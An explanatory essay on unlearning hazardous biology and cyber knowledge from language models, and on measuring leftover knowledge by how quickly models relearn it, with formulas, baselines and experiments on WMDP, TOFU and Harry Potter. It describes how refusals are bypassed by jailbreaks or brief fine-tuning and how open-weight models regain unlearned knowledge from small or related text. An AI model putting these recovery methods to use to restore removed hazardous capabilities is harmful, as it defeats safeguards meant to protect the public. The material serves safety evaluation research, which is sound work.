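# Relearning speed as a measure of hazardous knowledge left after unlearning

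## Unlearning, and the question of what is left

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge. The idea comes from privacy research. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) traces it to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who wanted to remove the influence of particular records from a model without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning now has a second use in large language models. Developers train these models on enormous and mostly unfiltered collections of text, a small part of which would help someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and they use unlearning to try to remove what the models learned from that part.

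It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. A model may fail a test on hazardous biology because the facts are gone from its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), or because it still has the facts but no longer gives them in its answers. One way to find out is relearning, in which a researcher trains the unlearned model a little further on related material and measures how much of the knowledge comes back. Relearning speed is measured by how few training steps, tokens or examples the model needs to reach a set score.

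### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which developers show a model many harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training discourages a model from using a capability on common inputs but leaves the capability intact. According to *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), refusal training steers the model's processing into a refusal state when a harmful request arrives. The internal states that lead to a harmful answer remain, and anyone who gets past the refusal can reach them. This can be done with a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to slip past the refusal, or with a short round of further training, which changes the model's weights. Neither method would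 recover knowledge that is absent from the weights, which is why *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) treats removal as a stronger assurance than refusal.

How much the difference matters depends on who has the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can filter requests and watch for abuse. It can also unlearn as the last step before serving, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, left later fine-tuning out of the threat they designed their method against. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options and cannot recall downloaded copies. Anyone downstream can then modify the model in any way they like, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call the defining challenge of open-weight safety. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be in the weights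 and survive further training by anyone who downloads them.

### Some terms from training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen body of text. At each step, the training program measures the model's error (its loss) on a small batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly to lower it. The learning rate sets the size of that shift. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a small set of extra weights that a researcher trains while the original weights stay frozen, so fine-tuning needs far fewer computing resources.

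As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the correct answer to a question, from those activations.

### Forget sets, retain sets and three methods

An unlearning method needs a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples on which the model should perform as well as before. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives the standard formulation, in which the method uses both sets to change a model's parameters from $\theta_0$ to new parameters $\theta_u$ that meet both goals. The retain set is needed because unlearning affects other abilities too. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes how an optimiser that overshoots can also erase neighbouring abilities and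 leave a model that produces gibberish.

In privacy work, the forget and retain sets divide up the training data. Lee and colleagues explain that for hazardous knowledge, the sets are curated collections that illustrate what the model should and should not be able to do, and they need not come from its training data. Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers behind their test questions as their biology forget set, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub as their cyber forget set. For the retain set they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because their method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common.

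Gradient difference is ordinary training run backwards on one set and forwards on the other. It minimises

$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where each $L$ is the model's prediction error on that set and $\alpha$ sets how much weight retention gets. Every step makes the model worse at predicting the forget text while trying to hold its performance on the retain text.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, works on activations instead of outputs. At one chosen layer it minimises

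$$\|M_{\text{new}}(t_f) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|M_{\text{new}}(t_r) - M_{\text{old}}(t_r)\|^2,$$

averaged over the tokens $t_f$ of the forget text and $t_r$ of the retain text, where $M$ stands for the activations, $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. The first term turns the activations on hazardous text into a strong signal with no meaning, which the later layers cannot process, and the second ties the activations on harmless text to their old values.

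Circuit breaking extends the same idea. The version that Zou and colleagues recommend uses low-rank adapters to push the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones (a cosine similarity of zero), and it penalizes any change on the retain set. They designed the method to stop harmful outputs in general, and O'Brien and colleagues later applied it to biological knowledge.

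Each of these objectives rewards a change in what the model outputs or computes when given hazardous text. None refers to where or how the weights store a fact, so a shallow adjustment that produces the change satisfies the objective as well as a deep one. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 observation by Jain and co-authors that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that further fine-tuning on a few examples can revive those capabilities. Li and colleagues had a similar worry about their own method, RMU. They wrote that because it changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Other families of methods do target storage. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes pruning methods that try to locate and remove the parameters responsible for some knowledge, though it also warns that forgetting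 may hold for one wording of a question and fail for another with the same meaning.

### The WMDP benchmark

Most studies of unlearning hazardous knowledge measure success with one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li and colleagues, a consortium that included the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, released it in 2024 after spending more than $200,000 to develop it. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The consortium applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity because it doubted that unlearning chemistry would be worth the loss of general ability.

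The questions are proxies, because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. They cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Domain experts flagged anything they thought sensitive, two more cross-checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the whole set for compliance with US export controls. Li and colleagues removed 122 questions during the biology review and kept them as a private test. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more hazardous knowledge, although it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues note that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since an attack also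 requires putting many facts together in the right order.

The evaluation software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer. The model never writes a reply, so a refusal cannot register. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4% on one small model but lowered accuracy on the cyber questions only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The model had learned to decline, but multiple-choice questions could still elicit what it knew.

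### Hidden or removed

WMDP detects hazardous knowledge in models that refuse to share it. It is much worse at detecting knowledge that remains after a method scrambles the model's internal computations, as RMU and circuit breaking are designed to do.

If a model can produce the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest, its expected score is $25 + 75k$ per cent. Li and colleagues report that RMU lowers the score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, which corresponds to a fall in $k$ from about one half to about 8%. But $k$ measures only the answers the model outputs. A model that always picked option A would also score about 25%, whatever its weights contained, provided the right answers were spread evenly over the letters.

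Deeb and Roger give the harmless example that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn this fact, and the model now does no better than chance at choosing between 1946, 1947, 1948 and 1949, however the question is worded.

In one case, the fact is gone. Nothing in the weights favours 1948 over 1949, and further training on the founding years of other institutions would teach the model to give confident dates without making it more likely to get this one right. In the other case, the weights still connect the organisation with 1948, but unlearning has stopped the model from using that connection to answer. Training on those same other institutions might restore this ability, and the model would then answer 1948 even though the training never supplied this organisation's founding year. Both models score 25% today, but only the second still holds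 knowledge that an attacker could recover.

Deeb and Roger turn this into a definition. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning process. The process has fully removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells an observer about another. Put less formally: had the organisation dated from 1949, and had all the training text given that year, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition suits only facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out a founding date in the Middle Ages, and no unlearning of a single fact would change that. Nobody can compute the quantity for a real model, since this would mean rerunning history with another answer, so in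 practice the definition sets a target for indirect tests.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level of weakened but recoverable knowledge between merely suppressing outputs and true forgetting. It places most gradient-based methods at the level of suppression. True forgetting, by its definition, must hold even against an attacker with full access to the weights, which it calls an open challenge. Although these distinctions are now familiar in the field, some researchers still infer forgetting directly from benchmark scores. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), for example, states that lower WMDP accuracy "indicates stronger forgetting" and reports accuracy close to chance (25%). Its method may remove the facts, but a score near chance cannot establish that.

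### A model that never saw the data

Relearning time could separate the two cases, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline. Any competent model learns something from fine-tuning on biology papers, even if it has never been trained on the subject. If an unlearned model regains its old score in 200 steps, that number has to be compared with how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need to reach the same score. Deeb and Roger regard the lack of a reliable baseline of this kind as the main problem with measuring relearning time.

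The natural baseline is a never-exposed model, which has the same design and training as the original but without the forget data. Lee and colleagues call it an oracle and define it as a model trained on the original dataset after perfect filtering of everything directly related to the unwanted capability. Other papers call it a retrained or data-filtered model. If an unlearned model relearns no faster than the never-exposed model learns, it has no remaining head start that fine-tuning can detect.

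Such models are rare because making one means repeating the most expensive part of a model's development. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls full retraining intractable at scale, and Deeb and Roger call filtering the data and rerunning pretraining impractical. Before retraining, someone has to find the forget data among hundreds of millions of documents, and Lee and colleagues judge labelling a whole pretraining set often infeasible. Most outside researchers never reach these problems because they have no say in how a company trains its model.

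O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, some with the full data and some after filters had removed documents related to biological threats. Filtering took under 1% of the training computation, and a filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. Training was expensive, so to save their budget for comparisons they took the models only as far as 50% on the WMDP biology questions, without trying to match the best models of that size. Even the filtered models are only approximately "never exposed", because a filter that uses keywords and a classifier will let some relevant documents through. It will also remove harmless ones that a fair comparison would have kept.

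Large models in public use usually have no matched twin of this sort. To measure relearning in them, researchers have to compare the unlearned model with the original, or choose fine-tuning data that cannot teach the answers they test.

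## How relearning speed is defined, and what it could measure

### From memorised syllables to image classifiers

The idea of measuring memory by relearning is older than computers. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned the same lists again. His savings score is the share of the original effort that he did not have to repeat:

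$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{effort to relearn}}{\text{effort to learn the first time}}.$$

A list that took 1,000 seconds to learn and 700 seconds to relearn would have savings of 30%. Ebbinghaus could get positive savings on a list he could no longer recite, so the method detected memories that a recall test missed. Similarly, a model that scores 25% on WMDP, which is chance level, may still have knowledge that the test misses.

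Hetherington and Seidenberg brought the savings score to neural networks in 1989. Hinton and Plaut had already found, in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), that a network can recover memories without being retrained on them. They taught a small network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings, and then five new pairs, which degraded its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, it at first improved almost as much on the other 50. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten. Because the pairs were random, those ten could not have taught the network the other 90.

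Their explanation is that each pairing is spread over many weights. Learning the five new pairs pushed all of those weights away from their old values, and retraining on any of the old pairs pushes them back. In a simple linear network, the transfer from one retrained pair to another equals the cosine of the angle between the weight changes needed to learn each pair, so there is none when those changes are at right angles. A fact could therefore remain in the weights and still not return when a researcher retrains the model on related facts.

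Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, degraded a similar network's memory in the same way, then trained it on five new pairs unrelated to the original 100. After one pass, performance on the original pairs had improved in 241 of 380 runs (63.4%), but by the sixth pass fewer than half the runs were still ahead of where they had started. When they disturbed the weights with random noise instead, 65.3% of runs improved at first and a majority stayed ahead for all 50 passes. They argue that, in a space with very many dimensions, moving from a random point around the old solution towards almost any other target at first brings the network closer to the old solution.

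A score can rise during fine-tuning because old knowledge resurfaces, whatever the fine-tuning data contain. But Harvey and Stone also mention that the extra training may only have made the outputs less extreme, which would lower the average error without restoring any memory. A network that had never learned the pairs might improve in the same way, but their experiments did not include one.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used relearning to test unlearning in image classifiers, and compared the results with a never-exposed network. They made classifiers forget either 100 pictures from one class or the whole class. They defined relearn time as the number of epochs (passes through the data) of retraining on the forgotten pictures before the loss reached a fixed threshold. One method they tested deleted the part of the last layer that outputs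 the unwanted class. The classifier then got every picture of that class wrong, although its earlier layers still held everything it had learned about the class. Another method, training in reverse on the forget data, also reached 100% error on a whole class. Yet these and the other simple methods they tested all let the network recover quickly. Golatkar and colleagues' own two methods, which add noise to the weights, gave relearn times closer to that of the never-exposed network.

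The never-exposed network also sets the target for an unlearning method. When the forget set was 100 pictures of one celebrity, this network misclassified only 15.3% of them because it had learned the face from other pictures. A method that raises the error to 100% in that case overshoots the target.

### Steps, scores and areas

Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, also used relearn time, and several ways of calculating it are now in use. Let $a_t(\theta)$ be a model's score on the targeted knowledge after $t$ units of fine-tuning from starting weights $\theta$. The simplest measure is the amount of fine-tuning the model needs to reach a chosen score $\tau$:

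$$N(\theta, \tau) = \min\{t : a_t(\theta) \ge \tau\}.$$

Researchers can count $N$ in steps, examples, tokens, epochs or seconds. Seconds depend on the hardware, and a step can cover eight short questions or 500 long documents, so tokens are usually easier to compare across experiments. If the model hasn't reached $\tau$ when the researcher stops training, the researcher learns only that $N$ is larger than the budget.

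A second option is to fix the budget $B$ and report the final score, $a_B(\theta)$. This always yields a number, but the choice of budget can hide differences between models, since none recovers with a very small budget and all do with a very large one.

Both measures ignore most of the curve. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use all of it. Their relearning convergence delay is the area between the model's error as it relearns and the lowest error it could reach:

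$$\mathrm{RCD}(\theta_u) = \int_0^{\infty} \left[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi(\theta^*)\right] dt.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forget set for time $t$, $\theta^*$ is the weights that fit the forget set best, and $\Phi$ is the error on that set, which can be the loss or one minus the accuracy. In practice, the gap is summed over a finite number of steps.

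The area depends on both how far performance fell and how fast it returns. In an invented example, two models reach the lowest possible error at the fourth step. Before that, the first has excess errors of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second has 0.2 each time. They take the same number of steps to reach the threshold, but the first has an area of 2.0 and the second has an area of 0.8.

Tran and Woo also derive an upper limit on the area when the training method is ordinary gradient descent:

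$$\mathrm{RCD}(\theta_u) \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left[L(\theta_u) - L(\theta^*)\right].$$

The bracket is the model's current excess loss on the forget set. The fraction is the condition number, the ratio of the loss surface's steepest curvature to its flattest, and a high value means that gradient descent makes slow progress. The proof assumes a loss surface shaped like a single bowl, which large neural networks do not have, but it suggests two different reasons the delay could be long. The model may be far from knowing the facts, or it may be at a point where gradient descent is slow, whatever knowledge its weights contain.

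None of these three measures includes a comparison. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, build one in with their anamnesis index (anamnesis is Greek for recollection), which divides the unlearned model's relearn time by that of the never-exposed model:

$$\mathrm{AIN} = \frac{N(\theta_u, \tau)}{N(\theta_{\text{never}}, \tau)}.$$

The value of $\tau$ is set within $\alpha$ per cent of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. An index near 1 is ideal. A value well below 1 means that the unlearned model relearns faster than a model that never saw the data, and a value well above 1 means that it relearns more slowly.

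The savings score carries over in the same way. Ebbinghaus compared his second learning with his first, but a language model's first learning of a fact is buried in months of training on everything else. The never-exposed model has to stand in for it:

$$S = 1 - \frac{N_u}{N_0},$$

where $N_u$ and $N_0$ are the amounts of fine-tuning that the unlearned and the never-exposed model need. With the same threshold and units, savings are simply one minus the anamnesis index. They are 1 if the model needs no fine-tuning at all, 0 if it has no head start, and negative if it is slower than the never-exposed model.

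Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as always better, and they designed an unlearning method to maximise it. Chundawat and colleagues regard an index far above 1 as a fault because it may reveal that someone has tampered with the model, which is mainly a privacy concern. A very long delay raises a different problem for hazardous knowledge. If a model relearns more slowly than one that never knew the facts, missing facts cannot explain the extra delay, so something else about its weights must be slowing it down.

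### Why a count needs a reference

When a task is very easy to learn from scratch, fast recovery reveals little about what was left in the weights. Chundawat and colleagues report index values of 211 and 212 for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They explain that the never-exposed model reached the target accuracy in a single epoch, which made the ratio's denominator very small.

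In another of their results, LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits, still recognised the supposedly forgotten digit 99.37% of the time after one of their two unlearning methods. It had plainly not forgotten the digit, yet its anamnesis index was 1, the ideal value. This is probably because both LeNet and the never-exposed model reached the target within the smallest amount of training the experiment could register. The ratio is informative only if the never-exposed model takes long enough to learn for a head start to show.

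The index works as intended on a slower task. On CIFAR-10 with a different network, the method that failed on LeNet scored 0.11 and Chundawat and colleagues' other method scored 0.81, which correspond to savings of 89% and 19%. The two methods left accuracies of 5.11% and 0% on the forgotten class, so the difference between them would have looked much smaller from accuracy alone.

A raw count is useful for estimating an attacker's costs. Deeb and Roger classify relearning time as a test of whether someone can cheaply make a model useful again at the unlearned task. If recovery takes an afternoon on one rented processor, a company deciding whether to publish the weights should care, regardless of how long a model never exposed to the knowledge would have needed.

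### Counting the head start in bits

Coding theory links learning speed to information in a more principled way. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. One also has the answers and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of $p$, an efficient code can send that answer in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer with a probability of 1 needs no bits, and one with a probability of one quarter needs two. After each answer, both people fine-tune their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical and later answers may take fewer bits to send.

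This is prequential coding, also called online coding. The total length of the message is

$$\mathcal{L}(D \mid \theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta^{(i-1)}}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the questions and answers in the dataset $D$, and $\theta^{(i-1)}$ are the weights after training on the first $i-1$ answers, beginning from $\theta$. The terms of the sum are the ordinary training losses during a single pass through the data, in bits. The code length is therefore another area under a learning curve. Unlike relearning convergence delay, it scores the model on every item before training on it, so a model gets no credit for repeating an answer it has just seen.

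The difference between two starting models is the number of bits that one saves over the other:

$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}(D \mid \theta_{\text{never}}) - \mathcal{L}(D \mid \theta_u).$$

Here is an example with invented losses. The dataset has 500 four-option questions, split into five batches of 100. The table gives the model's average loss on each batch, in bits per question, before it trains on that batch.

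| Starting model (invented losses) | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1,020 |
| Unlearned | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 700 |

The unlearned model saves 320 bits, about a third of the 1,000 bits needed to send all 500 answers to someone who knows nothing about them. A benchmark test before fine-tuning would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the unlearned model does worse on the first batch.

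The never-exposed model's loss stays at two bits because the invented facts are impossible to guess, each answer comes up only once, and the facts are independent, so learning one doesn't help predict the next. Even a very fast learner cannot do better on average. The unlearned model can improve only by drawing on something already in its weights. Deeb and Roger use the same kind of independence when they fine-tune on some facts and test on others. But in real biology, one paper explains part of the next, so a never-exposed model's loss would also fall as it read them.

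Bits are hard to picture, and some readers may prefer to think in amounts of data. Hernandez and colleagues proposed a suitable unit, effective data transferred, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They fine-tuned models pretrained on ordinary text to write Python code, and asked how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. If the pretrained model used $D_F$ tokens and the other one needed $D_E$, then the effective data transferred is

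$$D_T = D_E - D_F.$$

For unlearning, the never-exposed model replaces the one trained from scratch. If the unlearned model reaches a given loss after 20 million tokens and the never-exposed model needs 100 million to reach it (invented numbers again), the unlearned model has a head start of 80 million tokens. Savings are then $D_T/D_E$, or 80%.

Hernandez and colleagues found that the transferred amount grows with the amount of fine-tuning data, but far less than proportionally. If unlearned models behave similarly, their savings will shrink as fine-tuning goes on. A model's head start may look large after a thousand examples and small after a million, even though it began with the same knowledge in both cases.

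### What else can produce a head start

The 320 bits above depend on the training method as well as on what the model knows, so they can't be read as the amount of hazardous knowledge in the weights, even if the experiment were perfectly run. A code length shows how well one training method compresses the answers from one starting point, and a better method might compress them further. It is therefore an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible message, and the difference between two upper limits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the information in the weights. For example, an unlearned model might contain many of the facts in a form that fine-tuning is slow to reach, in which case the bits saved would be too low.

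Relearning speed can also overstate how much hazardous knowledge is left. The most obvious reason is that the unlearned model was trained on harmless biology that filtering removed from the never-exposed model's data, so it may pick up new facts faster because it is better at biology in general. Part of its head start would then come from knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

Test format has a similar effect. Early in fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, a model may mostly learn to put its answer in the form of a letter. Suppose this takes 30 steps, after which the unlearned model needs 20 steps to recover the facts and the never-exposed model needs 100 to learn them. Savings on the facts alone would be 80%, but the full counts are 50 and 130 steps, which give 62%. Now suppose instead that neither model knows any of the facts, both need 100 steps to learn them, and only the never-exposed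 model has to learn the format. The counts become 100 and 130, and the unlearned model shows savings of 23% on facts it does not have. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Researchers can partly correct for this by running the same two models on a control task, with questions in the same format about a harmless subject that both learned equally well. If the unlearned model in the table also saved 100 bits there, its estimated saving from the targeted facts would be 220 bits instead of 320. This estimate is rough because skill, format and facts interact, and familiarity with the format may also help a model use the facts.

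Unlearning can also make a model easier or harder to train, whether or not it removes any knowledge. Golatkar and colleagues' definition of forgetting suggests a way to allow for this. They treat relearn time as one of many "readout functions", meaning anything an attacker might compute from the weights. Forgetting succeeds if the readout has the same distribution for the unlearned model as for a never-exposed model, which may first be processed in any way that does not depend on the forget data. If unlearning adds random noise, a researcher can therefore add the same amount to the never-exposed model before comparing the two, so that the noise slows both. This is harder with RMU, because it needs forget text to work.

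Golatkar and colleagues also prove that no readout can differ more between the two models than the distributions of their weights do. A difference in relearn time that persists over repeated runs is therefore good evidence that the weights differ, but it doesn't show that the difference concerns the facts. Equal relearn times are weaker evidence that the weights are alike, since another readout might still differ.

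### How the settings can change a ranking

Chundawat and colleagues use a margin below the original accuracy because they noticed that some unlearned models regained most of their accuracy within a few steps but took a very long time to regain the last few points. They suggest a margin of 5–10%, because a narrower one gives unstable results and a much wider one pushes every index towards 1.

Even with a margin, learning curves can cross, so the choice of threshold can change which model seems to have kept more knowledge. As an invented example, suppose a never-exposed model needs 200 steps to reach a score of 50% and 500 steps to reach 60%. Unlearned model A needs 20 and 400 steps, and unlearned model B needs 60 and 150. At the 50% threshold, A has savings of 90% and B has 70%, so A seems to have kept more. At the 60% threshold, A's savings fall to 20% while B's stay at 70%, which reverses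 the ranking. Chundawat and colleagues describe a curve shaped like A's. A study that reports a single threshold should at least explain the choice, but reporting the full curves is better.

The learning rate can distort relearning speed even more. Suppose two models have one weight each, and both start at a distance of 1 from the value that encodes the fact. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss. The curvature is 1 for the first model and 30 for the second. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first model takes 45 steps to come within 0.1 of the target and the second takes only 4. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first takes 22 steps, while the second overshoots by more each time and never reaches the target. An experimenter who tried only one of these rates would therefore report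 a large difference between two models that started equally far from the fact, and the choice of rate would determine which one appeared to relearn faster.

A model that seems to resist relearning at one learning rate may relearn easily at another, so a fair comparison has to search for a good learning rate for each model separately, including the model never exposed to the hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger try several rates and keep the one that recovers the most knowledge, as an attacker would.

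## Recovery from small samples and from related text

The simplest way to test an unlearned model is to fine-tune it on some of the text it should have forgotten. But if the model regains its old score, the fine-tuning may simply have taught it the answers again. Researchers have therefore used fine-tuning data with less and less of the tested knowledge, from excerpts of the forgotten books to data the model was never meant to forget.

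### Excerpts from the forgotten books

"Who's Harry Potter" is a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter series. They trained it on passages in which generic words replaced the names and terms peculiar to the books. To test the model, they had it continue short passages about Harry Potter's world, and GPT-4 graded each continuation. A continuation scores 1 if it contains a name or detail unique to the series and absent from the prompt, 0.2 if it only fits the themes of the series, for instance by mentioning wizards, and 0 otherwise. The model's Familiarity score is the average of these grades.

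In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the unlearned model's Familiarity at 0.09, 77% below the original model's, which implies that the original scored about 0.39. They then fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books, once with 800 sentences and once with 8,000, or about 1% and 10% of the whole series. With 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the original's score before fine-tuning, but it still trailed the original fine-tuned on the same sentences. The training took little compute, since it used a small low-rank adapter on a single graphics card.

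It is much harder to say how much of this recovery came from retained knowledge. A model that had never seen Harry Potter would also learn that his friends are Ron and Hermione from 8,000 sentences, and it would get full marks for mentioning either of them when the prompt did not. Lynch and colleagues had no such model for comparison, so they could not measure how much of the rise came from new learning. The fine-tuned original cannot serve as this control because it already knew the books.

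Lynch and colleagues found better evidence of surviving knowledge without any fine-tuning. A model's Familiarity score rises when it uses the words that Eldan and Russinovich had trained their model to avoid, so Lynch and colleagues also gave both models trivia questions about the books. The gap between the models was much smaller when they had to choose between two answers, and the unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer questions.

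### Parts of the forget set that leave out the answer

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that excerpts from the Harry Potter books contain the answers to some test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned on part of the forget set and tested only on names missing from that part.

One of these experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Hu and colleagues took a small model, Phi-1.5, that had learned all of TOFU, and used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on text that mentioned only one book by each of the ten, and asked it to name the others. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, has two famous books, *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When asked for the second, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After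 30 steps of fine-tuning on text that mentioned only the first, it answered "Le Petit Sultan".

The control was a fresh copy of Phi-1.5, which had never seen TOFU, fine-tuned on the same text. It never named any of the missing books, whereas the unlearned model succeeded in 20% to 40% of cases, depending on how long the fine-tuning ran. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh copy had also not seen the 190 authors that the unlearned model was supposed to remember, so it had less practice with questions of this kind. But the titles are invented, and no amount of practice would lead a model to *Le Petit Sultan*. The test was also strict, counting "The Whispering Heart" as a failure because the real title was *The Whisper of Hearts*. However, ten authors are too few to estimate the percentage precisely.

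More fine-tuning did not always improve recovery. After 48 steps, the same model named Al-Kuwaiti's second book as "Promise by the River Algiers", apparently because it had begun to copy the title in its training text. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect in a Llama-2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter. They fine-tuned it on one of the books with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, then asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The model answered "Emily" before fine-tuning, "Hermione Granger" after 400 steps, and "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600, so testing it only at the end would have missed the recovery.

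A third experiment shows that facts repeated more often before unlearning come back more readily. Hu and colleagues had a Llama-2 model memorise long lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists, each cut off after "Anthony" so that "Mark" never followed. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When they had contained it three times, the model produced it in only 23% of tests after 17 steps, and when they had contained it once, the pair never came back.

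This fits Hinton and Plaut's account, in which retraining on one memory restores another only to the extent that both depend on the same weight changes. The pair that occurred once was in lists the model had memorised exactly, so failing to recover it does not show that unlearning removed it. Fine-tuning on related text is most likely to fail to recover isolated facts that appeared only rarely in the model's training data.

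### Public text about hazardous subjects

An attacker may have none of the forget set. Hu and colleagues tested this case on Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-3-8B models that had unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts. They picked 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 use public articles to write general background on the people, organisms and other things named in each. They then had GPT-4 remove any passage that gave the answer. Fine-tuning needed only one or two passes through the remaining text.

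The test consisted of 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, so that the models had to write their answers. GPT-4 had written background for at most 15 of these questions. It also graded the answers from 1 to 10, with higher grades for answers that responded to the question more effectively. One model averaged 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after subsequent fine-tuning. In a version of the experiment that used less compute, with low-rank adapters for the unlearning, Zephyr began at 5.92, fell to between 1 and 1.67 under three unlearning methods, and recovered to between 5.08 and 5.2.

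These grades reflect GPT-4's judgement of how well an answer addresses the question, so a fluent answer with mistakes may still score well. The unlearned models often wrote strings of repeated word fragments instead of sentences, so some of the rise from 1.27 to 6.2 must come from the model writing in sentences again rather than from recovered hazardous knowledge.

Multiple-choice accuracy is less open to this objection because the model does not have to write anything. A model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 24.67%, about chance. Fine-tuning on the background text raised its accuracy to 47.79%, and a German version of the text raised it to 43.76%, so the fine-tuning text did not need to share its wording with the questions. Fine-tuning on gibberish left it at 25.05%, which shows that not every disturbance of the weights undoes the unlearning. Ordinary, well-written text about another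 subject might also have worked.

The WMDP experiments lack the control that made the TOFU result convincing, which is to fine-tune a copy of the model that never learned the material. Hu and colleagues report this control for the invented authors, the lists of names, and an experiment in which a model had memorised passages from a Harry Potter novel word for word. In the Harry Potter experiment, the unlearned model reproduced some of the passages after fine-tuning on general facts about the characters. The same fine-tuning did not increase the overlap with the real text for a copy that had not memorised the passages (0.145 before and 0.141 after). WMDP had no such copy because Zephyr and Llama-3 picked up their biology somewhere in pretraining. Several paragraphs about a virus may also let a competent model work out an answer that the paragraphs never state.

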